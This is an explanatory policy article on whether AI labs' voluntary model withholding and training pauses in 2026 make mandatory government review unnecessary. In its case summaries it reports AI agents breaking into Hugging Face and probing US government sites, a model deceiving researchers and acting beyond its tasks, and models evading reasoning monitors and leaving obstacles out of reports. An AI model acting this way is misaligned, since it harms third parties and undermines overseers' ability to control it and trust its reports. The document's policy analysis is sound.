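# Does voluntary restraint by a few AI labs show that mandatory review is unnecessary?

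## What AI companies have held back, and what mandatory review means

Voluntary restraint is an AI developer's decision to withhold, limit or delay a model, or to pause work on it, when no law requires that. Mandatory review is a legal duty to let someone outside the company assess a model, whether or not that outsider can block its release. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US AI companies, held back several models, citing safety. In September President Donald Trump pointed to the industry's "self-policing" when he announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Some people conclude that mandatory review is unnecessary because the companies already do what a reviewer would make them do. Whether this "redundancy inference" holds depends on what the companies held back, for how long and why. It also depends on which kind of review is meant, because the term covers several different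 legal duties.

### Models, weights and release

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets through training. First, the model predicts enormous quantities of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached is called a frontier developer. Examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their newer models work as agents. Given a goal, they run code, use tools and browse websites for hours with little supervision.

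Most frontier developers release a model by keeping its weights on their own servers and selling access through an app or an interface for programmers. They can then watch how customers use the model, refuse some requests, and withdraw it if they have to. Other developers release a model by publishing open weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Anyone may then download and run the model, and nobody can recall it.

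AI models can pose risks before release, however. In July 2026 the public learned that several OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. A rule that applied only at release would have had little effect on that test.

### Four forms of restraint

A developer that wants to hold back has four main options. It can decide not to release a model, limit access to chosen customers or partners, or delay the release beyond when it had planned or could have released it. It can also pause training, the process that makes the model more capable, whether or not a release was near.

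These forms of restraint protect against different things. Declining to release a model keeps it from the public but doesn't change how it behaves inside the company, where staff and automated tests may still use it. Limited access lets defenders work with a dangerous tool before attackers have a similar one, but it depends on every partner's security. The value of a delay depends on what the developer does with the time. Only a pause in training addresses problems that arise during training, but it is also the hardest option for outsiders to check, because they can't see whether a training run is under way.

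### The record from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs of English. It published a much smaller version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, citing the danger that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model on 5 November, nine months after the initial announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The episode is fair evidence that a developer will delay releasing a model on a guess about misuse. It is weaker evidence about what a developer would do with a model that is really dangerous or has paying customers waiting for it, because as far as anyone could tell, GPT-2 was not dangerous and had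 no such customers.

The next case had much higher stakes. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered or patched. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, a commentary from the same month, the model could reportedly do this in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access to a handful of critical infrastructure providers and set aside $100 million to strengthen their systems against attacks by criminals with such a model. The stated aim was to give defenders a head start. Just Security noted that before the end of April there were reports that unauthorized users had got into Mythos anyway, which is a persistent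 risk of limited access.

Not everyone in Washington accepted Anthropic's reason. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on the company's quarrel with the government, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. A few weeks later Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it broadly available. The restriction on Mythos effectively ended after about two months, when Anthropic released Fable in June. Fable was a commercial version of the model with severe guardrails; questions about biology, for example, often went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Soon afterwards, US export controls forced the company to suspend Fable against its wishes.

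OpenAI's pause in August is the best documented of the episodes and the most complicated, because it involved two separate worries. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to the break-in. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper was published.

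The other worry was a coming model named Astra. OpenAI's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and sets capability thresholds with matching safeguards. The top threshold for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, while work that did meet them continued.

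A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the company's own framework required the slowdown. The slowdown was still voluntary in that OpenAI had written the framework and could change it.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In tests by experts, Astra had built a working attack that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. A limited set of organisations got access first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming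 days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted to a small group of testers.

Astra therefore still had the capability that had caused the alarm when it was released, and OpenAI was more certain of this than before, but the safeguards had changed. In the company's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead, using a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

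OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued with the release, also reported one change for the worse: Astra had become harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to write incriminating steps into its visible reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Publishing this against its own interest speaks for OpenAI's candour, but OpenAI also decided for itself that the overall balance was good enough to release the model.

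Anthropic's conduct in the same weeks is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But about two weeks later, it voluntarily disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, which the public had not known about. Nolan (2026) traced the decision to two incidents reported in late July in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

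OpenAI paused again in late September, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for access to Department of Education data. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again. OpenAI set the condition for restarting and would itself judge when that condition was met.

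Days later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October as a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal testing the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's concern was what the model would do by itself, whereas GPT-2 and Mythos Preview had raised fears about what people would do with them.

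News reports disagreed on what to call the decision. The Associated Press story that ran as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) spoke of a delay. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* the company had "chosen not to release" the model, and Gangwar, following the Wall Street Journal, called it a cancellation. Later events bear out the stronger word for the model and the weaker one for its capabilities. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, named GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, so the 6.1 version had dropped out of the line. (A model called GPT-6.1 Terra does appear on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra documents. Nothing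 there ties it to the cancelled Astra.)

The system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, only partly shows whether OpenAI had fixed the fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces its main findings. On most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the previous model on sale. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz took the similar scores as a sign that alignment had got worse, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The main findings don't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, the failed model that OpenAI rejected, so outsiders can't tell from them how much the two differ.

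The record looks mostly like one of delay. The wait was nine months for GPT-2, about two months for a guarded version of Mythos, just under four weeks for GPT-6 Astra and seven weeks for a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra. No developer in these cases gave up a capability for good. That doesn't necessarily count against the companies, since if four weeks were enough to build the safeguards, a longer wait would have been pointless. But it does mean that a developer's decision to go ahead usually needs assessing at least as much as its decision to stop.

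### Three forms of mandatory review

The mildest form of mandatory review requires the developer to tell an authority, or the public, what its model can do and what safeguards it has, and outsiders draw their own conclusions. A stronger form is compulsory outside testing, in which the developer must give the model itself to a government body or an independent evaluator, which looks for dangers that the company may have missed or played down. The strongest form lets an authority forbid a launch or postpone it until the developer meets some standard.

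The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the familiar example of a regulator with the power to block, since it can refuse a new drug. As Hyperdimensional pointed out, the law binds the FDA too. A statute lists the grounds for refusal, the agency must explain a refusal in writing, and the company can appeal, ultimately to a court. For AI, Just Security argued for a narrower power, closer to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. The regulator would test a model only once the developer wanted to make it broadly available, and could then withhold it from the market if the risk was unacceptable. It would have no power over training. Such a regulator could have reviewed Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra when their makers wanted to sell them, but not the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer.

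The claim that restraint has made "review" unnecessary may be true of one of these three duties and false of the others. If companies always stopped the same models that a competent regulator would stop, a power to block would never be used. Disclosure would still be useful, because outsiders would need some way to learn that the companies were choosing well. For the episodes of 2026, they have had to rely largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish. Outside testing would be redundant only if the companies' own tests also found everything an independent tester would find.

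### What the law required in December 2026

In the United States, federal policy rested on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 provides for a voluntary 30-day programme of government testing before release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Hyperdimensional nonetheless judged that frontier developers now need explicit approval in practice.

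Two states had gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to disclose what their models can do and how they reduce the risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as 50 deaths or more than one billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force in December 2026, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Just Security noted that neither law lets a regulator halt a release.

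The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document them and to reduce "systemic risks", such as serious harm to public health or security, but it gives companies much discretion over how far to reduce those risks. Enforcement began in August 2026. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and restrict it on the European market, but a developer does not need approval before launching one.

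In every case described above, therefore, the company held back voluntarily, since no authority had to approve a release in advance. This makes it appealing to infer that mandatory review is redundant.

### The redundancy inference in five premises

The record by itself shows only that some companies held back some models. Concluding from this that mandatory review is unnecessary requires five more premises, each of which could be false independently of the others. If any of them is false, the companies' restraint is not enough to show that review is unnecessary. Review might still be unwise for unrelated reasons, such as cost or political abuse.

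1. The known cases are a fair sample. Outsiders hear of a withheld model when the company announces it or a newspaper finds out. They rarely hear of a model that a cautious reviewer would have stopped and the company released. The premise is that the visible decisions resemble the rest, and that no selection effect (a distortion that arises when the cases one sees are not a fair sample of all cases) makes the companies look more careful than they are.

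2. Restraint lasts under competition. The delays of 2026 ran to weeks or a couple of months. The premise is that developers would also hold back for longer, at greater expense, and while a rival was taking their customers.

3. Restraint covers every developer that matters. The record above comes from two American companies, both of which keep the weights of their frontier models to themselves. For the inference to work, other developers, including foreign ones and those that publish open weights, must either behave in the same way or be unable to build anything dangerous enough to worry about.

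4. Restraint does not depend on the threat of law, meaning the prospect that government will impose rules if the industry fails to restrain itself. OpenAI and Anthropic made their choices while legislators were debating such rules and, in Anthropic's case, while the company was in open dispute with the administration. The premise is that they would have chosen the same with no rules in prospect. If they would not have, a government that cited their restraint as grounds for dropping the rules would remove one of its causes.

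5. Mandatory review would add nothing. Even if companies hold back reliably, everywhere and of their own accord, an outside reviewer might still catch errors that they miss, or give the public grounds for trusting a decision that it now has to take on faith. The premise needs a separate defence for disclosure, for outside testing and for a power to block. It also has a strict reading, on which review would bring no benefit whatever, and a looser one, on which the benefit would be smaller than the cost. The looser reading is easier to defend, but it requires an estimate of what review would cost and prevent, which no list of withheld models can supply.

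## The case that restraint makes mandatory review unnecessary

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Just after signing a voluntary accord with six of the companies, he told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump cast the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself.

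Trump only hinted at an argument, but others have made a serious one. They argue that AI companies have their own strong reasons to withhold dangerous models and know better than any agency which models are dangerous. They conclude that a mandate would add delay and expense without making anyone much safer.

### The White House accord

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. It calls for four layers of controls, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). First, each company is to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This monitoring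 covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord covers training, so it reaches further than a review that begins only when a company wants to sell a model. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether the model is safe enough to release. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, so a company with a high tolerance for risk could pass the audit if its controls worked as it designed them to.

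No one can enforce the accord, either. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It also names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). According to NPR, the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies committed to the measures whether or not that happens, and that they will meet regularly to agree on standards.

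The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at an event the same day. Zuckerberg and Amodei, who both signed the accord, were more guarded, and each called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken about ten days before the accord, in which 73% of respondents worried that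 AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Incentives to hold back

The case for relying on the restraint of 2026 is stronger if a reckless release would also hurt the company that made it, because the good intentions of a few executives would be a poor basis for policy on their own. A business that sells to a worried public has reason to avoid frightening it. Huang made the commercial case at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned". On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. He wanted OpenAI to be able to make confident safety claims "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety".

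Investors and courts may add to the pressure. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its own listing of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faced a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, Duball reported. Trump also relied on punishment after the fact. He expected people to use frontier models for good, and the Department of Justice, the FBI or the CIA to "nab" those who did not. Employees can add pressure too, because a company depends on researchers who can object to a release or resign over it. A developer under all these pressures might well behave much as a regulator would want.

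Each of these pressures has a weakness, however. Customers can punish a company for harm that they notice and care about, but Hugging Face was a bystander to an OpenAI test. Investors reward speed as well as safety, and the same prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Employees' warnings can be ignored. The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

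Liability is the most promising substitute for review because it can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. But the law is unsettled, and Anthropic's prospectus cited uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability, because it would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks. The senators evidently thought the existing incentives were too weak. Opponents of mandatory review could consistently support such a law, since it would leave the decision to release with the company, but they would then be arguing that liability makes review unnecessary, not that voluntary restraint does.

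### Expertise

Trump's other reason for leaving the matter to the companies was that outsiders would struggle to "get into these models", which are "very complex". This argument has some merit, because a developer sees all of training and can test unfinished versions every day. OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the model went on sale, when an outside agency might not yet have had a copy.

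The best example for this argument is the government's treatment of Anthropic's model Fable in June. According to an essay in Hyperdimensional, administration officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of Fable's safeguards and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When the company did not, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not check which users were American, so it had to withdraw Fable everywhere. Judging how serious a jailbreak is takes technical skill, but by the essay's account the officials who judged this one had little time, little technical background and a political grudge against the company. However, no statute set out how they should review a model, and the essay proposes one that would bind the government as well as the industry. The episode is therefore a strong argument against improvised government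 control but a much weaker one against a well-designed review.

Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists federal resources that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence. A developer may know best what its model can do, but the government knows more about the people who might misuse it. Trump's point about complexity is also hard to reconcile with the accord, which calls for every signatory to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. If private evaluators can learn enough to be useful, complexity alone doesn't rule out government evaluators or evaluators that companies are legally required to admit.

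A related objection is that mandatory review may be hard to enforce. Koonin (2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, considers rules for how people use AI within a country broadly feasible. But it argues that developing more capable systems at the global frontier poses a verification problem unlike those of earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. This may be a good reason to expect little from a mandate, but it doesn't show that voluntary restraint makes one unnecessary, because if outsiders can't verify that a developer is obeying a rule, they can't verify that it is restraining itself either.

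### Flexibility and cost

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, made the general case for leaving rules to companies in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*. He argued that a company can try out a safeguard on millions of users, measure what happens and change course. Google can do this without notice-and-comment rulemaking, the slow procedure by which US agencies publish a draft rule and consider the public's responses. He argued that states collect less data and often fail to repeal laws that don't work. Customers can also compare companies' rules and "vote with their dollar".

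The events of 2026 lend some support to the argument that companies can adapt faster than the law. In August OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, when it could not rule out a critical capability. It released GPT-6 Astra with new safeguards four weeks later. Congress moves more slowly. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force. A statute that prescribed particular tests could also become obsolete. A duty to give evaluators access to a model would probably last longer, because the evaluators could update their tests without a new law. However, a company that can tighten its rules within days can also loosen them that quickly.

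Frazier was writing in 2025 about state laws that reach beyond the state's borders, so he was not arguing from the withheld models. He thinks private governance needs a healthy market, with firms of all sizes regularly entering and leaving, which hardly describes frontier AI. He also conceded that companies may keep their results to themselves, and may even have an incentive to hide a safeguard that works very well for the public but hurts the business. An outside reviewer would be useful in that case. His solution is a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies share more information with the government in return for lighter penalties for certain harms.

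A mandate could also protect the largest developers from competition, because they can absorb legal costs more easily than startups can. Frazier noted that even updating a privacy policy can take about a tenth of a startup's monthly budget in legal fees, an expense a large company barely notices. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he also warned that an AI body similar to FINRA could decide which companies reached the market if the law made membership a condition for deploying certain frontier models. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and a broker it expels may have to leave the industry.

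The worry about startups is weaker when a law applies only to frontier developers, as California's does. Voluntary arrangements can also favour the biggest companies. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a voluntary framework for testing new models, and it did not publish the result. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A small company would struggle to prepare for a test if only its larger rivals knew what was in it.

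### Proof of redundancy or burden of proof

The strong version of the view is that the companies' restraint proves mandatory review is unnecessary. A more modest version is that it shifts the burden of proof to supporters of a mandate, who must now show what a mandate would add.

Trump and David Sacks, who advises him on AI, come closest to the strong claim. Sacks responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. But Trump didn't hold the claim consistently. He signed a text that refers to possible future legislation, and he told reporters that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", which would be unnecessary if the companies' self-policing were enough.

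Other opponents of heavy regulation tend to hold a view closer to the modest claim. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Two months earlier, in a statement in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026), he had criticised the unpublished testing framework, asking how the public would know that models had no major faults if nobody outside the process knew what was tested or what the results were. In a Washington Examiner article, he objected to inflexible rules that might stifle AI before people know what it is good for, but added that a light touch does not require the government to do nothing. OpenAI doesn't make the strong claim either, although its own restraint is part of the evidence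 for it. The company's blueprint presents the existing voluntary commitments as building blocks for a federal framework.

The modest claim has merit. Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that some AI companies will give up revenue for safety even when no law requires it, which a supporter of mandates could have denied before 2026. It is now reasonable to ask supporters to name a specific failure that voluntary practice allowed and that review would have caught. They can point to the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored, but they also need to say which kind of review would have helped, since a check just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

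The same record can support the opposite conclusion. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that showing that a practice works voluntarily is crucial to writing it into law later, because it gives legislators evidence that the rule will not backfire. If Anthropic and OpenAI can already delay models without ruining themselves, a law requiring similar care might be only a small burden. A defender of the modest claim can reply that legislation has drawbacks, such as rules that outlive their usefulness or officials who abuse them, and that these are harder to justify when companies already behave well. Resolving the disagreement then requires comparing those drawbacks with the harm from a dangerous model that a company wrongly releases. The record of restraint helps estimate how often that might happen, but not how bad it would be.

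### Sacks and the alarm over Mythos

In the spring, Sacks had made a different argument, which is hard to reconcile with the praise for self-policing. He suggested that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. About three weeks after Anthropic announced the restricted release, he praised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as perhaps "the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use" (quoted in Hyperdimensional). If he was right, Anthropic had kept a useful tool from most of the people who needed it, with little gain in safety, since a comparable model was soon widely available.

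Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) also reported in early May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. But equal capability doesn't show that the alarm was false. The few weeks before GPT-5.5 arrived may have been the longest head start defenders could get. Perhaps both models were dangerous and OpenAI was wrong to release GPT-5.5 so widely. According to Axios, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, so it does not seem to have treated the alarm as false.

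If Sacks was right that Anthropic had no need to withhold Mythos, then the best-known case of restraint in 2026 was a misjudgement. It would still show that a company will give up sales when it believes a model is dangerous, but not that the company can tell which models are dangerous. The argument that review is unnecessary depends on both. If Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos, then OpenAI seems to have misjudged the risk when it broadly released an equally capable model a few weeks later, unless better safeguards or the extra time for defenders made the difference.

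The two arguments are consistent if companies err on the side of caution, because a reviewer would then only add more needless delay. But one false alarm at Anthropic would be weak evidence that companies generally do this, especially since OpenAI made the opposite choice with a similar model. The public would also still be unable to tell a justified warning from an exaggerated one. Independent testing of Mythos could have helped settle whether Sacks or Anthropic was right.

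## The case that restraint shows why mandatory review is needed

Some people conclude from the restraint of 2026 that review should be mandatory, because the public was lucky in the companies it got and should not have to rely on luck. Some point out that nobody had the authority to overrule Anthropic if it had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. Others object to a private company choosing who could use such a model. Supporters of a mandate also note that the companies that held back have themselves asked for binding rules.

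### Dependence on goodwill

Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Just Security argued that the public had depended on Anthropic's goodwill. People had reason to be relieved that the company restricted the model, but no regulator had told it to, and none could have stopped a general release. The commentary also found it ironic that an administration opposed to regulating the leading AI companies was relying on the judgement of one with which it was in open conflict.

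ARI, an advocacy group, commended Anthropic's restraint but warned policymakers not to assume that other developers would do the same when their models became as capable. Tech Policy Press dismissed any safety regime that "depends on which CEO is in charge". The contrast between Mythos and GPT-5.5 gives that remark some support, because the public's exposure depended on which company had built the model, regardless of which company was right.

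The September accord did little to change this. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, had argued that month that voluntary measures were not enough, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for the Brookings Institution. In October, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

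The export controls on Fable in June showed that the US government could force a withdrawal, so the claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic now needs qualifying. But the United States still had no body required to examine such a model beforehand, and no legal standard for judging it.

The argument rests on how much harm a single bad decision could do. It doesn't depend on a prediction that the next company will choose badly, and it would hold even if every company so far had chosen well. Its strength depends on how likely a bad decision is and how often a reviewer would catch one, and the Mythos decision provides little evidence about either.

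### Who got Mythos

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to the essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*. A hospital group or foreign government that Anthropic did not choose got no head start and had no procedure for requesting one.

The essay's author, who helped to design Meta's Oversight Board, attributes much of the public's hostility towards AI companies to a sense that they are "usurping the powers of the state". On this view, choosing whose defences to strengthen first is a public decision, and Anthropic made it without public authority. OpenAI made a similar complaint when it announced its own security programme, which it said would avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, and in September it also limited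 the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

Choosing who could use Mythos was closer to an exercise of public power than a company's usual choice of customers. A customer who can't buy an ordinary product is usually no worse off than before, but Mythos could find flaws in software that almost everyone uses, so the people left out faced a new danger without the new defence. Speed is a better argument for leaving the choice to Anthropic than the comparison with ordinary companies. Anthropic could pick its partners at once, and a head start is of little use if officials take that time to hold hearings on who should get it.

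The objection applies even if Anthropic chose its partners perfectly, so a record of good decisions can't answer it. Most forms of mandatory review wouldn't answer it either. Disclosure and outside testing would leave the choice of partners with the company, and a regulator with the power to block a model would decide whether it could be sold, not who gets it first. To meet the objection, a law would have to set criteria for early access or let a public body choose the partners. The essay favors turning Glasswing into an independent body for the whole industry, with legally enforceable commitments from its members. It warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel whose members make competitors "beg for licenses".

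### What the companies have asked for

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for stricter AI laws. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Quartz (2026) quoted him as saying it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding regulation.

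The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would require frontier developers to test their most capable models and answer to the government for the results. According to The Decoder, developers would have to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Quartz reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

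Two days later the government forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that this order met none of those conditions. Anthropic's support for a blocking power is more credible because the government had just used one against it. But the process it described would also have helped it contest the order, so its position was not entirely against its own interest.

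The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

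The letter supports mandatory review less strongly than the number of signatures suggests. The signatories asked for the ability to slow the whole field in an emergency, and someone could want that without wanting an agency to assess each new model. The signatories evidently didn't think companies could manage such a slowdown by themselves, which counts against relying on voluntary restraint alone.

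Amodei's most detailed request came on 30 November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out what he wanted a law to contain:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess a frontier model whenever it began training one or started using one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
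2. Testing and a power to block. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could stop a commercial release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined administrative process.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
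4. A speed limit on self-improvement. For a set period after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human involvement.
5. Pacing. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power Amodei proposed, unlike Just Security's, would have covered the training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic paused during the summer. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

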